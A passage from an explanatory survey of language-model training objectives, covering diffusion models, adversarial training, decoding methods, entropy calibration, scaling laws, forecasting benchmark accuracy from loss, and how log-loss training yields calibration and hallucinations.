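This looks like BERT's objective with a varying share of hidden tokens. The weight 1/t makes the objective an upper bound on the log loss of the whole text, so unlike BERT, the model learns a distribution over texts. The model generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling in several per step. The tea and beer problem returns if it fills in too many at once.

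According to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers want an alternative to left-to-right (autoregressive) models because these generate one token at a time, which makes long texts slow, and can't easily go back and revise. In 2025 researchers scaled masked diffusion up to 8 billion parameters with LLaDA, whose results *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls competitive with those of Llama 3. The same paper says that Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion, also from 2025, produces commercial-grade text at five times the speed.

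*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. The figure was 20 for diffusion on continuous numbers and 23 for a version that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks. The paper reports substantially reducing the gap for masked diffusion. It also cites a finding that masked diffusion eventually overtakes autoregressive training when both repeat a limited dataset many times, which could become important if developers run short of new text.

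*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes at least part of the gap to a harder task, since a masked diffusion model has to predict tokens in any order, not just left to right. The model's reported loss is also only an upper bound on its true log loss.

By October 2026 there were open and commercial diffusion language models with billions of parameters, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). Their clearest advantage is speed. The same overview leaves open whether diffusion can make models more capable, and autoregressive models are still dominant.

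### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses two networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures. The discriminator gives each picture a probability D(x) of being real. The two compete over one number:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ln(1 - D(x))\big]$$

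where p is the distribution of the generator's output. The discriminator trains on ordinary log loss with two classes, real and generated. The generator trains to make that log loss worse.

The best possible discriminator answers q(x)/(q(x) + p(x)). If Model B were the generator, this would be 0.38 for "hot" and 0.97 for "cold", so the generator could do better by producing "cold" more often. Against a perfect discriminator, the generator's objective comes down to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m:

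$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.130 nats for Model B and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693, so the penalty for leaving out a real answer is always finite. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several by minimizing this divergence. The curve fit one peak well and ignored other parts of the data. Huszár thought this behavior explained why pictures from adversarial training look realistic.

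Adversarial training is a borderline case of training on a fixed objective. The formula above never changes, but the generator's loss comes from a discriminator that is also learning, so the same picture can score well early in training and badly later. If the discriminator were perfect at every step, the generator would in effect have a fixed objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Real discriminators are imperfect, and Theis and colleagues caution that the objective in practice can be very different.

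### Measures computed from samples

A generator trained this way produces pictures without giving them probabilities, so nobody can compute its log loss directly. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) describes the response, a large number of measures that need only samples. The most widely used for images is the Fréchet inception distance. A program runs real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

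$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_q - \mu_p\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_q + \Sigma_p - 2(\Sigma_q \Sigma_p)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single number per sample, the measure is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Applied directly to the café's temperatures, it gives the wide curve a perfect score of 0, even though that curve mostly produces temperatures at which nobody serves tea. The curve on the hot peak scores about 850. An image network supplies many numbers that reflect what a picture shows, so such an obvious failure is less likely, but the measure still compares only means and covariances.

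MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, does a similar job for text. It uses a language model to sort human and generated passages into clusters, then compares the fraction of human passages that fall into each cluster with the fraction of generated passages that do. It measures the KL divergence of both distributions from a range of mixtures of the two and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is similar but uses a single mixture. The MAUVE score is lower if the model generates implausible passages or fails to generate some kinds of passage that people write.

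People also judge models by looking at their samples. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) warns that this stopped being a good test of how well a model has learned a distribution once models could leave out some of the distribution's peaks. A model that draws one breed of dog perfectly may look better than one that draws all breeds fairly well.

### Likelihood and sample quality

Theis and colleagues showed that a model can produce excellent samples and still have a terrible log loss. One example is a program that stores its training pictures and replays them with a little noise. It does badly on new pictures because it gives almost no probability to anything outside its collection.

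The reverse can also happen. Take an excellent model p and a source of pure noise n, and combine them:

$$0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,n(x)$$

Suppose a model draws pictures from a distribution p 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. It gives every picture at least a hundredth of the probability that p does, so its log loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher per picture. The log losses of different models on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats, so this increase would be hard to notice. If the model produces stored pictures instead of noise, almost all its samples look perfect, and its log loss is still at most 4.61 nats higher than that of p.

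Log loss is partly right here, because the noisy mixture is bad only at producing pictures from nothing. Theis and colleagues point out that it would still be good at filling in the missing part of a picture. If the visible part looks like a real photograph, then under the mixture p is far more likely than n to have produced it, so p determines almost all of the answer.

Researchers at the time used a substitute for log loss that was worse. It places a small bell curve on each generated sample and measures how well the sum of these curves predicts real data. Higher scores are better, but on handwritten digits a crude model made from cluster centres scored 313 nats and real digits scored 243.

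The argument about mixtures also applies to text. If 99% of a model's 1,000-token documents were gibberish and the rest came from an excellent model, its log loss would be at most 0.0046 nats per token higher than the excellent model's. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, but the example shows that a model with a low average loss can still generate mostly gibberish.

### Small errors in long texts

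A more realistic problem is that a model gives unsuitable tokens a little probability at every step, since its errors can build up as it writes. Suppose it spreads 0.1% of its probability over thousands of unsuitable tokens and gets the relative probabilities of the other tokens right. This raises its log loss by only 0.001 nats per token, but a text of 1,000 tokens will probably contain at least one unsuitable token. According to Huszár, the model then has to continue a text unlike anything in its training data, and it tends to struggle to recover and drift into nonsense.

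One proposed remedy was scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces words in the training text with the model's own, so that the model learns to continue them. Huszár showed that this objective is improper, because the true probabilities no longer minimise it. In the source with tea and beer, suppose the text is "The beer was cold" but the model's own "tea" has replaced "beer". Training then raises the probability of "cold" after "tea". If the model's own word always replaces the drink, the best strategy is to ignore the drink and give "hot" and "cold" a probability of one half each. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling did well in an image captioning contest because training stopped before the model reached this optimum.

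Engineers more often leave the trained model alone and change how they draw tokens from it. The simplest option, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which avoids the leak but tends to produce repetitive text. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 is milder. It shifts probability toward the most probable tokens but still allows others. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from them. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

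If Model F's 10% leak were spread over thousands of words instead of all going to "purple", nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would keep "hot", "cold" and "sweet" and rescale their probabilities to exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With p = 0.8 it would also remove "sweet", which is a real continuation. Top-k sampling with k = 3 would keep the right three words here, but 3 would be far too few at the start of a story, where hundreds of words are reasonable. Nucleus sampling adapts the number of words it keeps to the context, though no single value of p is right everywhere.

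Truncation moves a model away from forward KL and towards reverse KL. The model produces fewer absurd tokens, but truncation assigns zero probability to every token it cuts, so log loss is infinite if a human writer uses one of them.

### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured how this drift changes with model size. They call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy over the text it generates equals its log loss on human text:

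$$\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,\ln p(x)}_{\text{log loss}}$$

A model with too much entropy writes incoherently, and one with too little repeats itself.

Training on log loss already ensures something close to this when the model is continuing human text. If we multiply all the logits z by a number s, the slope of the log loss with respect to s at s = 1 is the average over contexts of Σ p_k z_k − Σ q_k z_k. This slope equals the model's log loss minus its entropy. When training has reached a minimum, the slope is zero, so the log loss and entropy are equal. For example, after temperature scaling, Model B's entropy and log loss are both 0.950 nats.

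Zucchet and Linderman checked this equality on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models with public training data, and found that it held closely. They conclude that pretrained models tend to put probability on text outside the data distribution rather than being overconfident about common tokens.

The equality need not hold in contexts that the model wrote itself. Braverman and colleagues found in 2020 that the entropy of generated text starts out close to the log loss and then rises. They also proved that if a model's KL divergence from the truth is ε per token, its entropy at token t can differ from its log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01 nats, the gap could reach about 3 nats by the 900th token in the worst case. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) concludes from this bound that even a very low log loss may give little control over what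 a model generates.

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families, ranging from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and then generated up to 1,024 more. For stories and solutions, it also received the story's prompt or the problem. They used 5,000 examples of each kind and compared the average entropy per generated token with the average log loss on the human continuation. The entropy kept rising along the text, while the log loss stayed flat or fell slightly.

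In their samples from a Qwen model, excerpts with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token read like normal encyclopaedia text. Excerpts above about 5 nats were incoherent, and one at 7.6 was a jumble of symbols and code fragments. Excerpts below 1 nat included a long list of tropical storms and a passage that seemed to be copied from the training data. MAUVE scores were also lower when the entropy was very high or very low.

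Larger models were only slightly better. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve of the form error ∝ size^c to each family, where a more negative c means faster improvement. They also predicted c from a simple theory, in which a model's output goes wrong whenever it generates a token that appeared only once in its training data. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating one of these tokens shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens.

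| Text | α | Predicted c | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A model ten times as large has about 26% less error when c = −0.13 and 55% less when c = −0.35. Error on ordinary text falls slowly because ordinary text has more rare words and topics than computer code, so many that more data always brings in new ones.

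The theory predicts the correct order, but three kinds of text are little evidence for a general law. Its formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which only works for α above 1, so the positive prediction for Wikipedia is best read as "no improvement". Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their pretraining ends on cleaner, less varied text. They couldn't check this because the developers of three of the four families don't publish their training details.

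Lowering the temperature reduced the excess entropy, and about the same temperature removed it in small and large models. This may explain why people truncate both by about the same amount. But every reduction in temperature also raised the log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues treat this increase as a loss of diversity, because a model needs to cover everything people write to keep its log loss low. Further training to follow instructions also reduced the excess entropy and raised the log loss in most model families, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

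Cao and colleagues then asked whether this trade-off is unavoidable. In theory, a temperature applied to whole texts instead of single tokens can correct the entropy without raising the log loss, but it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible text. They propose an approximation that adjusts each candidate token y according to what would come after it:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \;\propto\; \exp\big\{(1 + \alpha_t)\ln p(y) - \alpha_t H(y)\big\}$$

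Here H(y) is the entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses y, and α_t is a setting for each position, unrelated to the α in the table. Suppose "sweet" and a garbled word have the same probability, but the rest of the text has an entropy of 20 nats after "sweet" and 30 after the garbled word. With α_t = 0.1, "sweet" becomes e (about 2.7) times as probable as the garbled word. Ordinary temperature scaling would leave them equally probable. The adjustment can therefore suppress a token that makes the rest of the text hard to predict while keeping one that is just rare.

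They prove that this method brings the entropy close to the log loss without raising the log loss above the original model's. The proof assumes that some fast algorithm can learn to predict H(y) accurately from examples. Neural networks may well be able to do this, but nobody has tested how accurately. The procedure also takes far too much computation to use as described, because it trains a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

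## Whether lower log loss brings higher accuracy

Making a language model larger does little to improve its entropy calibration, but it lowers log loss so regularly that developers can forecast a large model's loss from the losses of much smaller models. Users mostly want right answers, but accuracy is harder to forecast.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text, leaving out of the count the parameters that represent individual tokens. When the data didn't limit the model, its loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

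$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Halving the loss would require N to grow about 9,000-fold. Similar laws held for the number of training tokens (with an exponent of 0.095) and for computation (0.050). The network's shape had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

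This formula can't hold forever, because it would take the loss toward zero, and the loss can't go below the entropy of text. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it. GPT-3 and its smaller versions followed the trend over another two orders of magnitude of computation, with only small deviations.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

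$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of text. The other two terms are the loss added by a limited model and by limited training. If E is the entropy, these two terms add up to the model's KL divergence from the source.

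Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and got 1.82. They traced much of the difference to a fitting program that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. With their figures, the formula gives the following excess losses for two DeepMind models that took about the same computation to train:

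| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Excess from model size | Excess from limited data | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The refitted formula implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. Developers now often go well beyond 20, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

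The estimate of E is less certain than the trend. Under the original fit, Chinchilla is about 0.23 nats above the floor instead of 0.16. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models and finds a higher irreducible loss. The entropy of a text doesn't depend on which model predicts it, so at least one of these estimates must include something other than entropy. Part of the gap may arise because the loss reported for diffusion models is only an upper bound on their log loss. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is also no accepted explanation of why log loss follows a power law.

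Developers still use these laws to compare designs on small models before paying for a large one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this works with models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after a long search for good training settings such as the learning rate. They could fit an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings per model size, but could see no law in the results with only 4.

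Chinchilla's lower loss brought higher accuracy overall. Hoffmann and colleagues compared its loss with Gopher's on 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text, and Chinchilla's was lower on every one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four. In college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%, although a difference of that size could be chance if the test is short.

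### Sudden jumps in accuracy

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gives each correct token the same probability and a program samples the answer, the chance of a fully correct answer is that probability to the power of 20:

| Probability of each correct token | Log loss per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.0001% |
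| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.50 to 0.80 lowers the log loss by 0.47 nats per token but barely changes accuracy. Raising it further to 0.99 lowers the loss by only another 0.21 nats, yet accuracy rises by about 80 points. Someone who tracked only accuracy on a hundred questions would see no progress for a long time and then a large jump.

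*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularised the name "emergent abilities" for tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains their point that if x rises steadily, a metric like xⁿ can still appear to jump, especially when only a few models are plotted, while a metric linear in x does not. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues found no emergence under most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. They also deliberately produced similar jumps in image networks.

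The 2022 paper had already tried other metrics, and on three BIG-Bench tasks its jumps remained under scores that give partial credit for answers close to the right one. Some of those scores, such as BLEU, reward matching runs of several words, so they are not linear in the probability of each token either, which weakens this evidence. The survey also rejects the claim that the jumps "evaporate", and reports that breaks remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic.

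Du and colleagues gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, models performed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even when the metric was smooth. They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

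They also object to the smooth metrics themselves, because smooth progress on one need not mean that the model is getting better at the task. For example, two models might ignore the question and assign fixed probabilities to four options. One always gives the first option a probability of 1, and the other gives each option 0.25. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, both are right a quarter of the time. But their average Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75, so a model could halve its Brier score just by spreading its probability evenly.

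*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small networks trained to recall number sequences. Larger networks learned to recall after fewer examples, but networks of nearly all sizes learned to do so at about the same loss. In one test, the smallest network learned at a slightly higher loss.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are surely right about long answers that must match exactly, since multiplying the per-token probabilities is enough to produce a jump in accuracy. That doesn't explain why a multiple-choice score stays at chance while the loss falls. In both cases, forecasters can't extrapolate from the accuracy of small models that all score near zero or near chance.

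### The wrong options

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test can also fall when log loss on the right answer improves. Suppose a small model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 and "Sydney" 0.04, with the rest spread over thousands of other continuations. It picks Canberra, which is right. A larger model has learned that the answer should be an Australian city, which raises both probabilities, to 0.10 for "Canberra" and 0.15 for "Sydney". Its log loss on the right answer is lower, at 2.30 instead of 3.00, but it picks Sydney.

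When the right answer is "Canberra", log loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to "Canberra". Accuracy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. We can be sure that no other option has a higher probability only when the right answer's probability is above 0.5.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to forecast than pretraining loss. A forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers will change with scale, as well as the probability of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues studied how these probabilities change together as computation grows, and concluded that scaling laws for the wrong answers might be possible.

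### Forecasts tested on real tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues for a straight-line relation between accuracy and pretraining loss, after a simple transformation of the loss such as taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) had one. On the other 28, accuracy had no trend, was very noisy, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as the loss fell.

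Lower loss can still go with higher accuracy on the 61% of tasks counted as failures. A task where accuracy jumps late counts as a failure here because the jump couldn't have been extrapolated from small models, even though lower loss did go with higher accuracy in the end. Some failures also depend on the set-up. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in those of another team, which used more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's models showed no trend because their losses were all too similar.

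The text used to measure the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a set of web pages, with models trained on the RedPajama dataset. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do better.

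Apple researchers were more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They skipped the loss and related accuracy Q directly to training computation C:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.2, for example, a benchmark score of 37% would rise to 53% with ten times the computation and to 67% with a hundred times. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that chance performance counts as zero. The formula has no irreducible term, because a perfect model could answer every question correctly if the benchmark has no mistakes.

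They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more computation. The predictions were off by about 2% on average, compared with 6% to 7% for the usual method, which first predicts loss from computation and then accuracy from loss. A separate table gives the direct formula an average error of 4.7% over all twelve benchmarks, so the 2% figure may understate its error. Loss and accuracy were still closely related in these models. An S-shaped curve fitted to the loss explained over 95% of the variation in accuracy. The usual method did worse because errors in its first step carried over into the second.

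These results conflict less with the 39% than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used a single training recipe and popular benchmarks, kept tokens per parameter at 20, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. When they trained on C4 alone, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so no formula could have forecast progress on those tasks.

Loss is a much worse guide to accuracy when comparing models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by log loss on 10 million tokens of web text. They compared this ranking with accuracy on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.25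 on three of the six. The models had different training data and had been trained further after pretraining, which may have changed their loss on web text in ways unrelated to their reasoning ability.

Patel and colleagues then ran each model over solutions written by three strong models and recorded 80 statistics of its predictions. A weighted combination of these statistics reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights. When they allowed only one statistic, the one chosen most often was a form of next-token accuracy that gave extra weight to rare tokens. Next-token accuracy is the share of tokens where the model's top prediction matches the solution. A log loss on solutions, weighted by a strong model's probabilities, reached a correlation of only 0.33, so measuring loss on more relevant text did not solve the problem by itself.

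An average over all tokens can also hide a large improvement on the few that matter. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has learned to calculate, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.002 nats per token. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore forecasts accuracy from the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Loss can also be a poor guide for models trained on chemical data. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), the loss of such models fell steadily as model size and training data increased, but on some tasks it did not predict how well they would do.

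### When log loss can stand in for accuracy

Pretraining loss is most useful to a developer who is comparing versions of one model trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining data and the same perplexity have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokeniser, and Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 work on small models. However, some models with nearly equal losses differ in what they can do. The developer should measure every loss on the same held-out text, in bits per byte if the tokenisers differ.

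To forecast accuracy on a particular task from loss, a developer needs several models that already score clearly above chance, with losses far enough apart to show a trend. If small models are still at chance, a falling loss doesn't show when accuracy will start to rise. If the developer changes the training data, for example by adding more code, the old relation between loss and accuracy may no longer hold.

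Log loss gives a firm guarantee only when it is measured on the answers themselves. If a model picks a wrong answer because it is the most probable one, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.5, and its log loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Therefore

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{answer}}}{\ln 2}$$

where L_answer is the average log loss of the complete right answer. If L_answer is 0.1 nats, the model gets at most 14% of the questions wrong. Above 0.69 nats, the bound allows any error rate. It is most useful for questions with a single correct wording, because a model that spreads its probability over several good phrasings will have a high loss on each of them.

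## Calibration and false statements in models trained on log loss

A language model that gets many questions wrong can still be useful if it is calibrated, because its probabilities then show which answers to doubt. Log loss pushes a model towards calibration. Base models, which have had no training after pretraining, are often close to calibrated, and this is partly why they state falsehoods.

### Why log loss favours calibration

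A model has not finished training if its log loss can be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of a group of outputs by some number other than 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure miscalibration. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

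Let q(T) be the total probability that the source gives to a group T, and p(T) the total that the model gives it. After rescaling, the loss is

$$L(s) = L(1) - q(T)\ln s + \ln\big(1 + (s-1)\,p(T)\big)$$

The second term comes from multiplying the group's probabilities by s, and the third from making everything add up to 1 again. The size of the slope at s = 1 is

$$\delta = \left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \big|p(T) - q(T)\big|$$

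The gap between the two totals, δ, equals the steepness of the loss, so whenever δ is above zero, a small change in s will lower the loss.

In the tea example, Model B gives "hot" a probability of 0.98 when the true probability is 0.6, so δ is 0.38 for the group containing only "hot". The loss is lowest when s is about 0.03, which changes the model's probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same as temperature scaling produced. The gap is now zero, although the probabilities of "cold" and "sweet" are still wrong.

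In Kalai and colleagues' theory, T contains every text to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. Even a model that gives all texts the same probability has a δ of zero, so a small δ is a weak condition. Anyone with access to the probabilities can estimate δ by comparing how often training texts and generated texts pass the threshold.

The argument assumes that the network can make this adjustment and that training will find it, much as Błasiok and colleagues assumed for deep networks in general. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers because their developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers care more about the error rate, so they often keep training while the loss on test images rises.

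### Calibration over tokens and over meanings

The best-known evidence on a large model comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it assigned to each option with how often that option was correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's two calibration plots to support their argument, since reinforcement learning has a different objective, which gives no reason to expect calibration.

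Each answer in that test was a single letter. Open questions are harder to score, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. Log loss treats them as separate outputs, so it isn't obvious that a model trained on log loss would assign calibrated probabilities to meanings.

To measure this, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. They took the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the 50 as the model's confidence. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

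Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering the combined probability of all phrasings of its top answer to 60% would reduce its log loss by an average of about 0.023 nats on these questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that Błasiok and colleagues' theorem also holds when answers are grouped by meaning, so a model whose loss can't be reduced by such adjustments is perfectly calibrated.

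But the network has to make the adjustment token by token, starting with the first. Before it has written anything, it therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up with each answer. Under the theory, a base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can easily learn to predict its own answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are right. This part of the theory rests on weaker proofs and on the assumption that pretraining finds every easy improvement.

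Three predictions follow. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training on an objective other than log loss can break calibration. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated, although earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size.

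Models with further training were often overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained on log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones (direct preference optimisation), was much less well calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics, where confidence is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the right answer and the other 20 each give a different wrong answer, the most common answer is right but the confidence is only 60%. When this happens on most problems, a model's most common answer can be right nearly every time while its confidence is far below 100%.

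Only the first prediction could clearly have been proved wrong, and "nearly all" leaves room for some exceptions. The other two predictions are that calibration *can* fail, which is compatible with almost any result. They also don't specify whether models would be overconfident or underconfident. Models that had further training and reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

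A separate experiment tested the mechanism more directly. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict the models' own final answers on GSM8K. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well. This result supports the theory, but the experiment covered one family of models and one dataset. The experiments also measured only the probability of the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the probabilities of all possible answers to be calibrated, because the necessary adjustments are too complex to learn.

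### False statements from true data

A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If its confidence is 20% on a set of hard questions, it will get about four in five of them wrong. A language model writing a sentence has to pick one continuation, unlike a weather forecaster, who can announce a 20% chance of rain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that calibrated probabilities inside a model do not by themselves reach the user.

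Suppose someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Without other evidence about the date, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss gives all 365 dates the same probability. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from it is wrong 99.7% of the time. A wrong date stated as the person's birthday is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

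The model could write "I don't know" instead, but its expected log loss is lowest when it does so as often as the training text does. Suppose the training text answers such questions with a date 90% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. A model that matches these proportions, and divides the 90% evenly among the dates, has an expected loss of about 5.6 nats. A model that writes "I don't know" 99% of the time has an expected loss of about 9.5 nats. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because the people who wrote them didn't know which facts the model would lack.

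### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues generalise the birthday example by proving that generating only valid statements is, in a certain sense, at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. They use a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the source and half are drawn at random from E, the set of all plausible false statements. Any language model can be used as a classifier on this test by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E.

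If the source contains no errors, then for any language model

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

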